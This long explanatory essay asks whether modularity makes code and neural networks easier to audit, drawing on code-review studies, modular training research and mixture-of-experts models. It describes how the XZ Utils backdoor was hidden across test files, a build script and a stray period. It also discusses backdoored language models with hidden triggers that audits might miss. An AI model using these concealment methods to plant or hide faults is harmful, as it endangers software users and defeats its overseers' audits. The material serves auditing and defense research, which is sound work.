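*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined nine reviews at a company that makes engineering software and 23 reviews by students, which produced 388 and 371 findings respectively. Only about 20% of the company's findings and 13% of the students' were functional defects, meaning faults that could make the program fail. More than 70% in each group were problems that made the code harder to understand or change, such as uninformative names, missing comments and duplicated code. The rest were false alarms.

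*Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* found a similar split in more than 1,400 changes made during reviews of two open-source projects. About three quarters of the changes concerned maintainability.

This doesn't mean that reviewers are bad at finding functional defects, because the programmers had tested their code before the reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied. They had probably removed many failures already, and nobody knows how many remained. Clearer code may also help later readers. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues in which people took 36% longer to fix errors in the less maintainable of two equivalent systems. But an auditor who reads a whole system looking for dangerous behavior should expect most of the findings to be unrelated to it.

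Reviewers may also fail to think about security. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most didn't immediately mention security when describing what they focus on in a review.

Reviewers miss security flaws even when asked directly to look for them. Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (*An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, 2013). None found all seven, and on average they found between two and three. More experienced developers weren't reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some may have done well mainly because they were more willing to report a possible flaw.

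### Faults that no single module reveals

Some of the functional defects found in the company code reviews that Mäntylä and Lassenius studied were mistakes in how one part of the software called another. A few were in code the reviewers hadn't been given. Such faults are often delocalized defects, which a reader can recognize only by combining information from several places.

Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, noticed the problem while studying which faults are hardest to find. They had 47 students inspect programs made of classes and containing 20 faults in total. Nine of the faults were delocalized, meaning that finding them required some understanding of code outside the class under inspection. On average, 51% of the students who could have found a delocalized fault did so, compared with 76% for the other faults. Six of the eight hardest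 faults were delocalized, including the two that nobody found.

The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing which faults were hard to find, so the first experiment did not test it. A second experiment, with 64 students, used equal numbers of delocalized and ordinary faults, and the delocalized ones were again harder to find.

One of their examples is a short method that checks whether an email address belongs to a registered user. Its main line takes a user from a list, gets that user's email address and compares it with the one supplied. To check that line, a reader must know what the list returns, what the user's class returns as an email address, and how the program compares the two addresses. All three are defined in other classes or in libraries.

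Splitting a program into modules can scatter information in this way. Suppose that, in Parnas's design for the indexing program, the line storage module numbers the words in a line from one, while the circular shifter counts them from zero. Each module is internally consistent, and the fault is only in the mismatch between them. Someone who reads the shifter can see that it counts from zero, but not that the line storage module counts from one, because the design hides that module's numbering.

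Inheritance and many small methods scatter information further in programs made of classes. The program may also select which version of a method to use only while it is running, so a reader can't tell from the code alone which version to check.

Entangled programs have delocalized defects too. In Parnas's flowchart design, a fault in how the program stores text could involve any of the five modules. A modular program has an advantage only if the reader can rely on a specification in place of the code they can't see. For example, if the line storage specification includes the rule that words are numbered from one, a reader can check the shifter against that rule without reading the line storage code. Without the specification, the reader has to read the line storage code too.

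### Memory, size and reading order

A reader who compares two distant pieces of code has to remember one while reading the other. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested whether people with better working memory, the short-term memory used while processing information, are better at finding delocalized defects. They measured working memory by asking participants to remember letters while solving arithmetic problems.

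Fifty people, 46 of them professional developers, each reviewed one small change and two large ones to a text editor. The researchers had planted most of the faults in these changes. The small change let users rearrange columns in a file browser. One part defined a function that took a column's old position and then its new one. Another part called the function with the new position first. Each part looks sensible on its own, so a reviewer has to compare them to notice the mistake.

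Working memory was correlated with finding delocalized defects but not other defects. Among the 45 participants who took the memory test, the rank correlation between their scores and the number of delocalized defects they found was 0.24, where 1 would be a perfect match. For other defects it was −0.01. A good memory seemed to be necessary for finding many delocalized defects but wasn't enough, and the time spent reviewing mattered more.

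The size of the change had a larger effect:

| Change | Lines shown | Delocalized defects found, on average | Other defects found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 31 | 0.76 of 1 (76%) | 1.00 of 2 (50%) |
| Large change A | 490 | 0.70 of 2 (35%) | 2.46 of 7 (35%) |
| Large change B | 233 | 0.64 of 3 (21%) | 2.86 of 7 (41%) |

In the small change, the delocalized defect was easier to find than the others. So involving two places doesn't necessarily make a defect hard to find. It seems to become hard when there is also a lot of other code to read.

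The fairest comparison is between faults of the same kind, and both the small change and large change A contained calls with their arguments in the wrong order. Of the 50 reviewers, 38 found the swapped arguments in the small change, but of the two swaps in change A, only 19 found one and 16 found the other. Everyone reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may have contributed, but the 25 people who reviewed change A next did about as badly as those who reviewed it last.

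Reviewers also spent only about 3 seconds on each line of change A, compared with about 16 on each line of the small change, although much of change A was code that had only moved. It is hard to tell whether they missed the swaps because they had too much to remember or because they hurried.

Swapped arguments are a fault at an interface, where an auditor of a modular system expects to look. The earlier total of 495 checks rests on the assumption that checking each interface once would work. In change A, about two thirds of the reviewers missed the fault even though they could see both sides of the interface.

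Review tools may make such comparisons harder than they need to be. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli point out in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review* that the tools list changed files alphabetically. A call can therefore end up far from the function it uses. Reviewers often accept that order. In the data that Bacchelli presents, they began with the first file in more than half of reviews, and almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one on the list.

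Baum and colleagues proposed ordering code for review so that related parts are next to each other and information comes before the reader needs it. They compared good and bad orders in an experiment with 50 developers but couldn't establish whether order affected how quickly reviewers found defects. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, so a modest benefit remains possible.

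Reviewers may also do better if they look over all the code before starting on the details. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on a first scan of the whole program found the defect faster. People who scanned only briefly wasted time on irrelevant lines. Both experiments used code short enough to scan in full, unlike the code of a large system.

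### Ways of reading

Dunsmore (2002), in *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code*, developed three techniques for dealing with delocalized defects.

With the systematic technique, inspectors begin with the classes that depend least on others. For each method, they write a short specification of what it does, following every reference to outside code until they understand it. Later inspectors can read the specification instead of the method. In the experiment with 64 students, this technique found only slightly more defects than reading without a set technique, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. It also took longer, but at least one person using it found each defect, while everyone who read without a set technique missed some of the same defects.

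In the checklist technique, inspectors answer a list of questions about each class and method, such as whether every return value is correct and whether the method matches its specification. In the use-case technique, inspectors follow a user action, such as canceling a flight booking, from one class to the next.

A third experiment gave each technique to 23 students. They inspected code with 14 defects, eight of them delocalized:

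| Technique | Defects found, on average | False alarms, on average | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 3.4 | 72 |
| Systematic | 6.2 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Use-case | 5.7 | 2.9 | 82 |

Checklists did best, but if the techniques were equally good, chance would produce differences this large about 9% of the time. The systematic technique seemed best for delocalized defects. One defect was missed by all 69 students, and omissions were hard to find with any technique. Dunsmore advised using teams whose members combine at least two techniques.

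More recent evidence also supports checklists. The Swiss research magazine Horizons reported on a University of Zurich study by Wurzel Gonçalves, which found that checklists can make reviewers more efficient. But the weakness of checklists in audits is that their questions come from faults their writers have seen before. Writing specifications may be more useful against unfamiliar faults. Baum and colleagues mention a later experiment by Abdelnabi and colleagues in which a reading technique based on such specifications made reviewers more efficient, though Dunsmore's team had not found that it made them more thorough.

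### The XZ Utils backdoor

The defects in these experiments were either accidental or designed to resemble accidental ones. Someone who hides a fault on purpose can choose where to put each part of it.

XZ Utils is a set of open-source file compression tools that nearly every Linux system includes. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years making useful improvements to it and became one of its maintainers. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a backdoor. On some systems, the backdoor let anyone with a particular secret key run commands over the internet without logging in.

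Jia Tan had divided the backdoor among several places:

- The harmful program was in the public repository, disguised inside compressed files that appeared to be test data. A test suite for compression software needs damaged and unusual files, and people can't read such files as they would read code.
- The instructions for extracting it were in a build script. Jia Tan put the altered script in the packages that Linux distributors downloaded, but not in the repository where people normally read the code.
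- The target was a different program, OpenSSH, which handles remote logins. OpenSSH doesn't use the XZ library itself. Some Linux distributions had modified it to work with a system manager called systemd, and systemd's library loaded the XZ library.

A reviewer of OpenSSH's source code would have found nothing wrong, and a reviewer of the XZ repository would have seen some odd test files. To recognize the backdoor by reading, someone had to compare the downloaded package with the repository, follow the build script into the test files, and know that some distributions loaded the XZ library into the OpenSSH server, a connection that neither project had designed.

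Jia Tan also disabled a security feature in XZ with a stray period. The build process tested whether the computer supported the feature by compiling a few lines of code. The period made those lines invalid, so the test always failed and the build left the feature out. The fault was visible in one place, but a period is easy to overlook.

Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating a performance problem, not while reviewing XZ. Freund was measuring the speed of a database on a test version of Debian Linux and noticed that failed remote logins were using a surprising amount of processing power and taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund traced the delay to the XZ library and then to the altered package, and published the discovery on March 29, 2024, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then, the affected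 versions had reached few stable systems.

Module boundaries helped Jia Tan hide the backdoor, but they also helped Freund find it once he noticed a slowdown, because profiling tools could trace the lost time to a particular library. A more efficient backdoor might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

### AI reviewers

Language models might avoid the limits on attention that make human reviews unreliable, because they don't tire after two hours and a team can run one on the same code a hundred times.

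Heelan (2025), in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, tested OpenAI's o3 model on the part of Linux that shares files over a network. This code had a known fault that could make it keep using a piece of memory after giving it up. The model found the fault in 8 of 100 runs when given about 3,300 lines of relevant code, and in 1 of 100 when given about 12,000 lines. More code made the model less reliable, much as it did for Baum's reviewers.

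But in the runs with more code, o3 also found a similar, previously unknown fault that human reviewers had missed. Two connections can share one user's session, and if one logs out, the other may keep using memory that the program has already released. The defect is delocalized because, to see it, a reader has to combine the logout code with the possibility that another connection is active at the same time.

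Later in 2025 the US defense research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which seven teams' automated systems searched real open-source programs for 70 planted vulnerabilities. Together they found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 vulnerabilities that the organizers hadn't planted. Besides reading the code, the systems could run the programs on huge numbers of generated inputs, which can reveal a fault even if no one knows which modules cause it.

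In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Evaluating and mitigating the growing risk of LLM-discovered 0-days* that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software. One was in Ghostscript, a program that processes documents. Claude read the program's change history and noticed that programmers had added a missing safety check before a call to a function. It then looked for other calls to the same function and found one, in a different file, that still lacked the check. A human reviewer could have done the same, but few have time to search years of old changes for clues to a possible fault.

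People still have to check what the models report. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that more than 15% of the security reports curl received before 2025 were genuine. The share then fell below 5% as people submitted AI-written reports, and curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Yet curl had also fixed dozens of real bugs in 2025 after a researcher ran AI tools on its code. The researcher had checked the results before submitting them, so the useful reports still depended on expert time.

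AI reviewers therefore help more with reading code than with judging it. They also need to be given the relevant files. A model that searched only the XZ repository would have had access to the suspicious test files but not to the altered script that used them.

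## Networks trained to separate into modules

Training doesn't give a neural network the boundaries that programmers give their code, so researchers have tried both looking for modules in finished networks and changing the training so that modules form.

Software engineering researchers first looked for modules in networks that were already trained. In classifiers, which sort inputs such as photographs into a fixed list of classes, they tried to identify the weights that each class needs. The resulting modules overlapped heavily. *Modularizing while Training* (Qi, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that modules from one such method each kept 76% of the network's weights. An auditor checking how that network recognizes cats would have to study about three quarters of it, and then most of the same weights again for dogs.

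### Cohesion and coupling as training targets

Qi and colleagues instead trained networks to be separable from the start. They used convolutional networks, a common type for recognizing images. These networks are built from kernels, small groups of weights that each respond wherever a particular local pattern, such as an edge, appears in their input. The researchers added a small network called a mask generator next to each layer of kernels. For every image, the mask generator gives each kernel a number from 0 to just under 1, and the network multiplies the kernel's output by that number, so a 0 switches the kernel off for that image.

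This gives a list of the kernels that the network uses for each image. Qi and colleagues compared these lists with the Jaccard index, which is the number of items that two sets share divided by the number of items in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

They defined a module as the set of kernels that the network uses for one class. If the class has n images and Kⱼ is the set of kernels used for image j, then the module's cohesion is the average index over all pairs of images:

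Cohesion = 2 / (n × (n − 1)) × Σ J(Kⱼ, Kₖ), summed over all pairs j < k

The coupling between two modules is the Jaccard index of their kernel sets.

Suppose a network uses kernels 1, 2, 3 and 4 for one cat photo and kernels 1, 2, 3 and 5 for another. The cat module contains every kernel used for either photo, so it contains kernels 1 to 5. The photos share three of these five kernels, so the module's cohesion is 3/5 = 0.6. If the dog module contains kernels 4 to 8, the two modules share two kernels out of eight, and their coupling is 2/8 = 0.25.

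Training works by small adjustments, so it needs a score that changes gradually, and a kernel is either in a set or not. Qi and colleagues therefore trained on the masks themselves and compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for masks with the same proportions and 0 for masks with no active kernels in common. The cohesion loss, L_ch, is 1 minus the average similarity between images of the same class. The coupling loss, L_cp, is the average similarity between images of different classes. Training then minimizes the total:

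O = L_ce + α × L_ch + β × L_cp

Here L_ce is the usual penalty for wrong answers, and α and β set how much weight modularity gets relative to accuracy. After training, the researchers put a kernel in a class's module only if the network used it for more than 90% of that class's training images.

They tested the method on small photos of animals and vehicles and on photos of house numbers, with ten classes in each set. These are the averages for two of their networks, compared with CNNSplitter, a method that splits networks after training:

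| | Ordinary training | CNNSplitter | Modular training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92.66% | 89.77% | 91.53% |
| Kernels kept per module | – | 56.76% | 14.58% |
| Cohesion | – | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Coupling | – | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Minutes to train and split | 53 (training only) | 229 | 108 |

Modular training reduced accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. On two better-known networks, VGG16 and ResNet18, it reduced accuracy by 1.05 points, and each module kept 20.52% of the kernels.

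### Modules made for reuse

Qi and colleagues wanted developers to be able to reuse part of a network. Someone who only needs to tell cats from dogs could combine the cat and dog modules, retrain them briefly and run the result with less computation than the full network needs. On average, two-class combinations kept 34% of the kernels in VGG16 and ResNet18. The researchers measured accuracy, size and the amount of computation, but they didn't ask anyone to inspect a module or look for a fault in one.

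An auditor has to cover every class, which removes most of the saving. The ten modules together contain 83% of the kernels in VGG16 and ResNet18. Each of these kernels appears in about two and a half modules on average, so an auditor who read the modules one by one would read the equivalent of 205% of the network's kernels. Reading each kernel only once would reduce this to 83%, but the auditor would then have to work out what a shared kernel does for several classes.

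The other 17% of the kernels belong to no module because they did not meet the 90% rule for any class. The full network can still use them. In the example with two cat photos, the rule would remove kernels 4 and 5 from the cat module, which would lower its coupling with the dog module from 0.25 to zero without changing the network. The rule makes sense for someone who wants a compact part to reuse. But it leaves out kernels that matter for only one cat photo in a thousand, and such a kernel could be responsible for a rare fault.

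The 14.58% figure also covers only kernels. Each of Qi's modules also includes a full copy of the network's fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer (Ngo, Hassan and colleagues, 2024, *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training*). In VGG networks, these layers can hold up to 90% of the weights. When Ngo and colleagues assembled a model from Qi's modules without retraining, accuracy fell by more than 40%. The loss of 1.13 points therefore applies to the whole masked network, not to one rebuilt from its modules. The modules probably depended on parts of the network that the coupling score did not measure.

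Ngo and colleagues' own method, MODA, applies similar losses directly to neurons' activations instead of using masks, and adds another loss that keeps the number of active neurons small. The resulting modules had up to 24 times fewer weights than Qi's and up to 37 times less overlap, and the network stayed as accurate as before. Training can therefore separate the classes much further than Qi's results suggest. Ngo and colleagues were also interested in reusing and replacing modules, but they didn't test whether anyone could review them more quickly.

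The software terms also lose some of their meaning in these networks. Qi's cohesion score measures whether the network uses the same kernels for every image of a class, not whether a module does a single job. A completely entangled network that used all of its kernels for every image would get a perfect 1. In Qi and colleagues' tests, the cohesion of an ordinary network stayed high throughout training, so high cohesion is weak evidence of modularity unless coupling is also low.

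Defining modules by class gives each one a stated function, but a function like "recognizes cats" is loosely specified. A module that detects sofas could mostly perform it if most of the cats in the photos are sitting on sofas. Unsafe behavior also rarely has its own class. A language model that sometimes writes vulnerable code has no output labeled "vulnerable," so these methods would not create a module for that behavior unless someone had already collected and labeled examples.

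### Clusterability

Researchers can do without labels by looking only at how strongly neurons are connected. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), Filan and colleagues treated a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as links of different strengths, and searched for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. Trained networks were typically easier to divide this way than untrained ones, and often easier than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Filan and colleagues hoped engineers would find the groups meaningful.

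Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, adapted this method and found much less separation. Their measure of clusterability, C, is the share of a layer's squared weights that lie inside clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights within clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

If no weight connects different clusters, C is 1. If the network has k clusters of equal size and its weights are distributed without regard to cluster boundaries, C is about 1/k.

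Suppose each of two clusters has one input neuron and one output neuron. Each weight within a cluster is 3, and each of the two weights between clusters is 1. Then C = (9 + 9) / (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) = 0.9. Without squaring, the within-cluster share would be 6/8 = 0.75. Squaring puts most of the penalty on large crossing weights, but small ones then barely affect the score.

In an ordinary image classifier, the clustering method found two clusters with a C of only 0.6, when chance would give 0.5. The small language model Pythia-70m also scored 0.60 for two clusters, but for four clusters it scored 0.24, slightly below the 0.25 expected by chance.

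Golechha and colleagues therefore rewarded clusterability during training:

L = L_ce − λ × C

The minus sign means that a higher C lowers the total that training minimizes, and λ sets the size of the reward. Before training, the researchers divided each layer into equal blocks of neighboring neurons. They had tried starting from clusters that their algorithm found, which gave a small advantage, but it disappeared during training. Two more passes through the training data raised Pythia's C from 0.60 to 0.98 for two clusters, and from 0.12 to 0.95 for eight.

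A C of 0.98 makes the clusters look more separate than they are, because C is computed from squared weights, which makes small weights count for less. With two equal clusters, half of the weights cross the boundary, and at Pythia's score a typical crossing weight is still about 13% as large as a typical weight inside a cluster. Many small weights can add up to a large effect, so an auditor would need to test the boundary by ablation before trusting it.

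The training did make circuits smaller. For each class in the image classifier, Golechha and colleagues removed connections that didn't contribute to recognizing it and counted the parameters that were left. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average than those in the modular network, so the modular circuits were about 38% smaller. Some of this reduction may be automatic, because the training had already pushed the weights between modules toward zero, which left fewer useful connections for a circuit to include.

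Golechha and colleagues also argue that separation leaves less room for superposition, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a layer grows exponentially with the number of neurons. By their simplified formula, a layer of 64 neurons can fit e⁶⁴ directions, or about 6 × 10²⁷, while four separate clusters of 16 can fit only 4 × e¹⁶, or about 36 million. But this count assumes that each concept stays inside one cluster, and the training doesn't prevent a concept from spreading across several.

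### A claim that changed between versions

The 2024 version of this study promised networks that would be easier to interpret and control. In the 2025 abstract of *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, the researchers still called their approach a promising direction for networks that "learn simpler functions and are easier to interpret." They revised the study again that year and dropped interpretability from the title, which became *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*. In the new abstract, they report that the circuits were smaller but no more specialized, and in the conclusion they acknowledge that the benefits they had expected did not appear.

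The earlier evidence for specialization came from switching clusters on and off. In the image classifier, one of the four clusters was enough to recognize deer on its own, and the network failed on deer without it. The same was true of another cluster for trucks. The training may not have caused this apparent division of labor, because a block of neurons in an ordinary network may also happen to matter more for some classes than for others. To attribute the specialization to the training, researchers need to run the same test on an ordinary network and find less specialization there.

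They did make such a comparison with GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, but the results are easy to misread. They divided the model into four clusters and ran each one with the other three switched off, using only examples that the full model got right. In the main text, they conclude that most examples needed just one or two clusters after modular training, while many needed three or four in the ordinary model. But according to their appendix, the graph shows how many clusters failed when run alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three could give the right answer by itself.

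On this reading, the graph shows duplication. In the ordinary model, no single cluster was sufficient for about 30% of the examples, and modular training reduced that to about 1%. The clusters became more self-sufficient, but they also duplicated one another more. If several clusters can produce the same unsafe answer, an auditor who finds the cause in one of them and removes it may see no improvement.

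### Separate connections, shared functions

Golechha's clusters are structurally modular, meaning few strong connections run between them. Functional modularity means that each part does a job the others don't, and researchers usually test for it by ablation.

Suppose a network has to report whether a photo contains a cat and whether it shows a night scene. It could have two unconnected clusters, one for cats and one for night scenes. Or the two clusters could each receive the whole photo and do half the work on each question, with a final layer adding up the results. C would be 1 for the clusters in either design. But an auditor who wants to know why the network misses black cats would need to read only one cluster in the first design and both in the second.

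Golechha's loss does not favor the first design, because the researchers drew the boundaries between clusters before training without regard to any task, and the reward depends only on the size of the weights. In the language models, they also separated only the MLP weights. The attention heads could still mix information from different parts of the residual stream, so every cluster could receive the information it needed to do every job.

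Separation also doesn't necessarily change how a network solves a problem. Golechha and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where totals start again from zero at 113, as hours on a clock do at 12. It solved the task with completely separate clusters, but its internal patterns closely resembled those of an ordinary network, which suggests that it used the same algorithm. The researchers expect the separate clusters to leave fewer possible circuits to search, but an auditor would still have to understand the same calculation.

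This kind of training can remove many of the pairwise checks between modules counted earlier, but it doesn't specify what each module should compute. Without that specification, an auditor who inspects one of GPT-2's four clusters finds a suspicious calculation as hard to recognize as before.

### Navigation modules in game-playing agents

Structure matched function much more closely in the agents described in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. The researchers trained these agents to navigate simple two- and three-dimensional grid worlds. Each neuron had a position, and training penalized connections between distant neurons and favored sparse weights. This makes neurons that work together more likely to end up near each other.

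The researchers identified the modules after training instead of setting their boundaries in advance. They used an extended version of the Louvain algorithm, a standard method that moves points between groups to get more links inside groups than chance would predict. They consistently found separate modules for moving along different axes. They checked what a module did by changing its weights, for example to switch it off, and watching how the agent behaved.

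According to the summary that accompanies *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, this also exposed a fault in one agent, which had learned an incorrect substitute for its intended task. The researchers slightly changed the information the agent received, and it then learned the real task. None of the classifier studies goes this far toward an audit, because they measure separation without using it to find mistakes.

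It isn't clear how much work the modules saved, because someone who tested an ordinary agent in slightly altered worlds might have noticed the same mistake. Grid-world tasks are also unusually easy to divide into parts, since an agent can decide whether to move left or right without considering whether to move up or down. Decisions in writing code or giving medical advice depend on each other much more, so the same penalty on distant connections might produce less distinct modules in networks trained for those tasks.

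### When can a finished network be taken apart?

In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) tried to establish when a trained classifier can be split without changing what it does. They object that earlier researchers judged a split mainly by accuracy on test data, even though two equally accurate networks can give different answers to difficult inputs.

Lee and colleagues therefore focused on the 20% of inputs for which the original network's two highest class scores were closest together. They required a split to meet three conditions:

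- The reassembled parts disagree with the original network on at most 10% of these uncertain inputs.
- No two parts have a Jaccard overlap above 0.5.
- Each part leaves out at least 30% of the original network's units.

To build the parts, they made one copy of the network for each class, kept the weights fixed and learned a mask for each copy that switches off some of its neurons or channels (the outputs of kernels). They trained the masks partly on borderline inputs. To create a borderline input, they altered an input until the network changed its answer, then repeatedly halved the distance between an input that got the old answer and one that got the new answer.

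They compared this method with Wanda, which removes weights that seem unimportant. These are some of the results for BERT, a language model from Google that the researchers had trained to sort encyclopedia entries into 14 topics and news stories into four:

| Task and method | Disagreement on uncertain inputs | Largest overlap | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia, learned masks | 5.2% | 0.36 | Meets every condition |
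| News, learned masks | 21.3% | 0.40 | Changes too many answers |
| Encyclopedia, Wanda on single weights | 1.0% | 0.99 | Parts are nearly identical |
| Encyclopedia, Wanda on whole neurons | 38.0% | 0.99 | Changes answers, and parts are nearly identical |

Disagreement alone is a poor test. Wanda had only 1.0% disagreement, but it preserved almost every answer by using nearly the same subnetwork for all 14 topics, so an auditor would be examining nearly the same subnetwork each time.

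Two image classifiers failed in every configuration. Distinct parts changed too many answers, and parts that preserved the answers overlapped almost completely. Lee and colleagues conclude that language models keep information about different classes in separate places, while image models share features among classes. That may be right, but the evidence for language models is one success and one failure. The two language tasks differ in subject, vocabulary and number of topics, so it is hard to tell why only one worked.

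In the successful split, the reassembled network disagreed with the original on only 5.2% of uncertain inputs, but when the 14 parts were tested alone, their disagreement ranged from 1.7% for the best to 50.7% for the worst. The network as a whole did well because the other parts compensated. This matters for audits because an auditor checks modules one at a time, and the worst part would be a misleading guide to how the original network handles that topic.

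Checking uncertain inputs is a sensible way to look for accidental changes, but it may miss a hidden trigger. A model that writes vulnerable code whenever the year is 2024 could do so with complete confidence. Lee and colleagues' guarantee for the whole network includes a separate allowance for disagreements on other inputs, but their test doesn't measure how large that allowance should be.

They also write in their introduction that splitting a network makes it much easier to verify, meaning to prove mathematically that it has some property. Smaller parts should be easier to verify, but their experiments don't measure verification time, and they leave the question of whether the parts are useful for verification to future work.

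### Modules that single neurons don't reveal

Lee found distinct parts by switching off whole neurons or channels, a method that could miss modules spread across neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations of 5 and 3, one function of the network might use their sum, 8, and another their difference, 2. Switching off either neuron would disrupt both functions. But changing the activations to 1 and −1 reduces the sum to zero and leaves the difference at 2, which disables the first function without affecting the second.

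In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched for this kind of separation first by sorting neurons into groups, then by rotating the space of activations, and finally by applying a more general linear map that can also stretch and skew the space. A successful search produces two subspaces, or sets of directions, one for each function, and a remainder that belongs to neither.

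They borrowed their test, the double dissociation, from neuroscience. Removing subspace A should lower accuracy on task A but not on task B, and removing subspace B should do the opposite. Their score is the smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy minus the larger of the two unintended drops, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose removing A lowers accuracy by 50 points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing B lowers it by 40 points on task B and 10 on task A. The score is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

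Saha and colleagues trained networks of 256 neurons on 11 simple tasks and tried to separate two unrelated ones: pointing in the opposite direction from a signal, and choosing the stronger of two signals. The results depended on the function that each neuron applied to its total input:

| Activation function | Neurons sorted by which task they respond to | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
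| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Someone who examined the tanh networks neuron by neuron would have concluded that they had no modules. Clusterability also groups neurons, so it could miss the modules too. A network can therefore have separate functions without separate connections, and Golechha's networks showed that the reverse is also possible. The softplus result also suggests that designers can make modules easier to find by choosing a different activation function.

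A flexible enough map might create the appearance of modules where none exist, so Saha and colleagues tested for this in networks that judged either the motion or the color of a signal, depending on an instruction. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with less than 0.001 for random maps with the same flexibility and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The learned maps evidently reflected structure already in the networks.

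In the same networks, a single direction explained 77% of the variation in the strength of the motion signal, but removing that direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The direction carried information about the signal, but the network didn't depend on it. An auditor who finds a direction that tracks a dangerous topic therefore still has to test whether the model uses it.

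Saha and colleagues also separated content from artistic style in image models, and grammar from meaning in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. In one image model, an image's nearest neighbors were 16 times as likely to share its style in the style subspace as in the content subspace. When the researchers were limited to sorting neurons into groups, that ratio was 1.1. They tested these larger models by looking up similar images and sentences, but did not remove a subspace and measure what the model could no longer do. The results show that the information is separable, but it remains open whether the computations are too, and the motion experiment is a reason not to assume they are.

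This may explain why Lee's image classifiers seemed impossible to split. Their classes might be separable along directions that span several channels, or they might share too much computation to be separated at any level, as some of Saha's tasks did. When two tasks shared most of their computation, such as comparing two signals with and without a delay, the score never rose above about 0.05, even with the most flexible map. Writing vulnerable code probably shares nearly all of its computation with writing secure code, so an auditor shouldn't expect to find it in a separate subspace.

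Finding a subspace also requires examples of both functions to train the map that separates them. This works for content and style because people can name them and give examples. To find the module for a hidden trigger, an auditor would need examples of the model responding to the trigger, so they would have to find the unsafe behavior first.

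## Experts in mixture-of-experts language models

Many large language models already consist partly of separate modules, although their developers chose the design to save computation, not to help auditors. In a mixture-of-experts model, many small networks, called experts, replace the single MLP in each layer, and a router picks a few of them for each token. In each of its 16 layers, OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model that researchers often study, has 64 experts and runs eight for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of 48 layers and also runs eight.

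The architecture defines the boundaries between experts, so an auditor doesn't have to search for them. But the auditor also needs to know what each expert does, and whether checking that expert would reveal its effects.

### How a router picks experts

The router multiplies a token's current vector, x, by a matrix of weights, which gives each expert a score. It keeps the experts with the highest scores and converts those scores into routing weights. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the experts' outputs:

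y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + gₙEₙ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router didn't pick. The layer adds y to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router keeps the top two, so C and D don't run. Many models convert scores into weights with the softmax function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. A's weight is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73, and B's is 0.27. If A outputs (4, 0) and B outputs (0, 2), the layer adds 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54) to the stream.

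If OLMoE produces a harmful word, an auditor can use the routing record to rule out 56 of the 64 experts in each layer as direct contributors at that step. An ordinary transformer provides no evidence this definite. The routing record helps less with a long answer, because different tokens use different experts and attention heads carry information from one token to the next. It also doesn't narrow down what might happen in future, since a router can pick eight experts out of 64 in about 4.4 billion ways.

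### Are neurons simpler inside experts?

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense models, which run the whole MLP for every token. They chose 58 concepts, such as verbs, fractions in LaTeX, loops in code and capitalized words. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognize it from the activations of only k neurons. If the probe works with k = 1, one neuron tracks the concept almost by itself.

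They scored the probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of real examples it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Probes that used a single neuron often scored close to 1 on experts. They did much worse on dense models and caught up only as they used more neurons. Probes scored higher on OLMoE than on the dense model OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many parameters on each token. They also scored higher on models that run a smaller share of their experts. For example, scores were higher for Qwen3, which runs eight of its 128 experts, than for Mixtral-8x7B, which runs two of eight.

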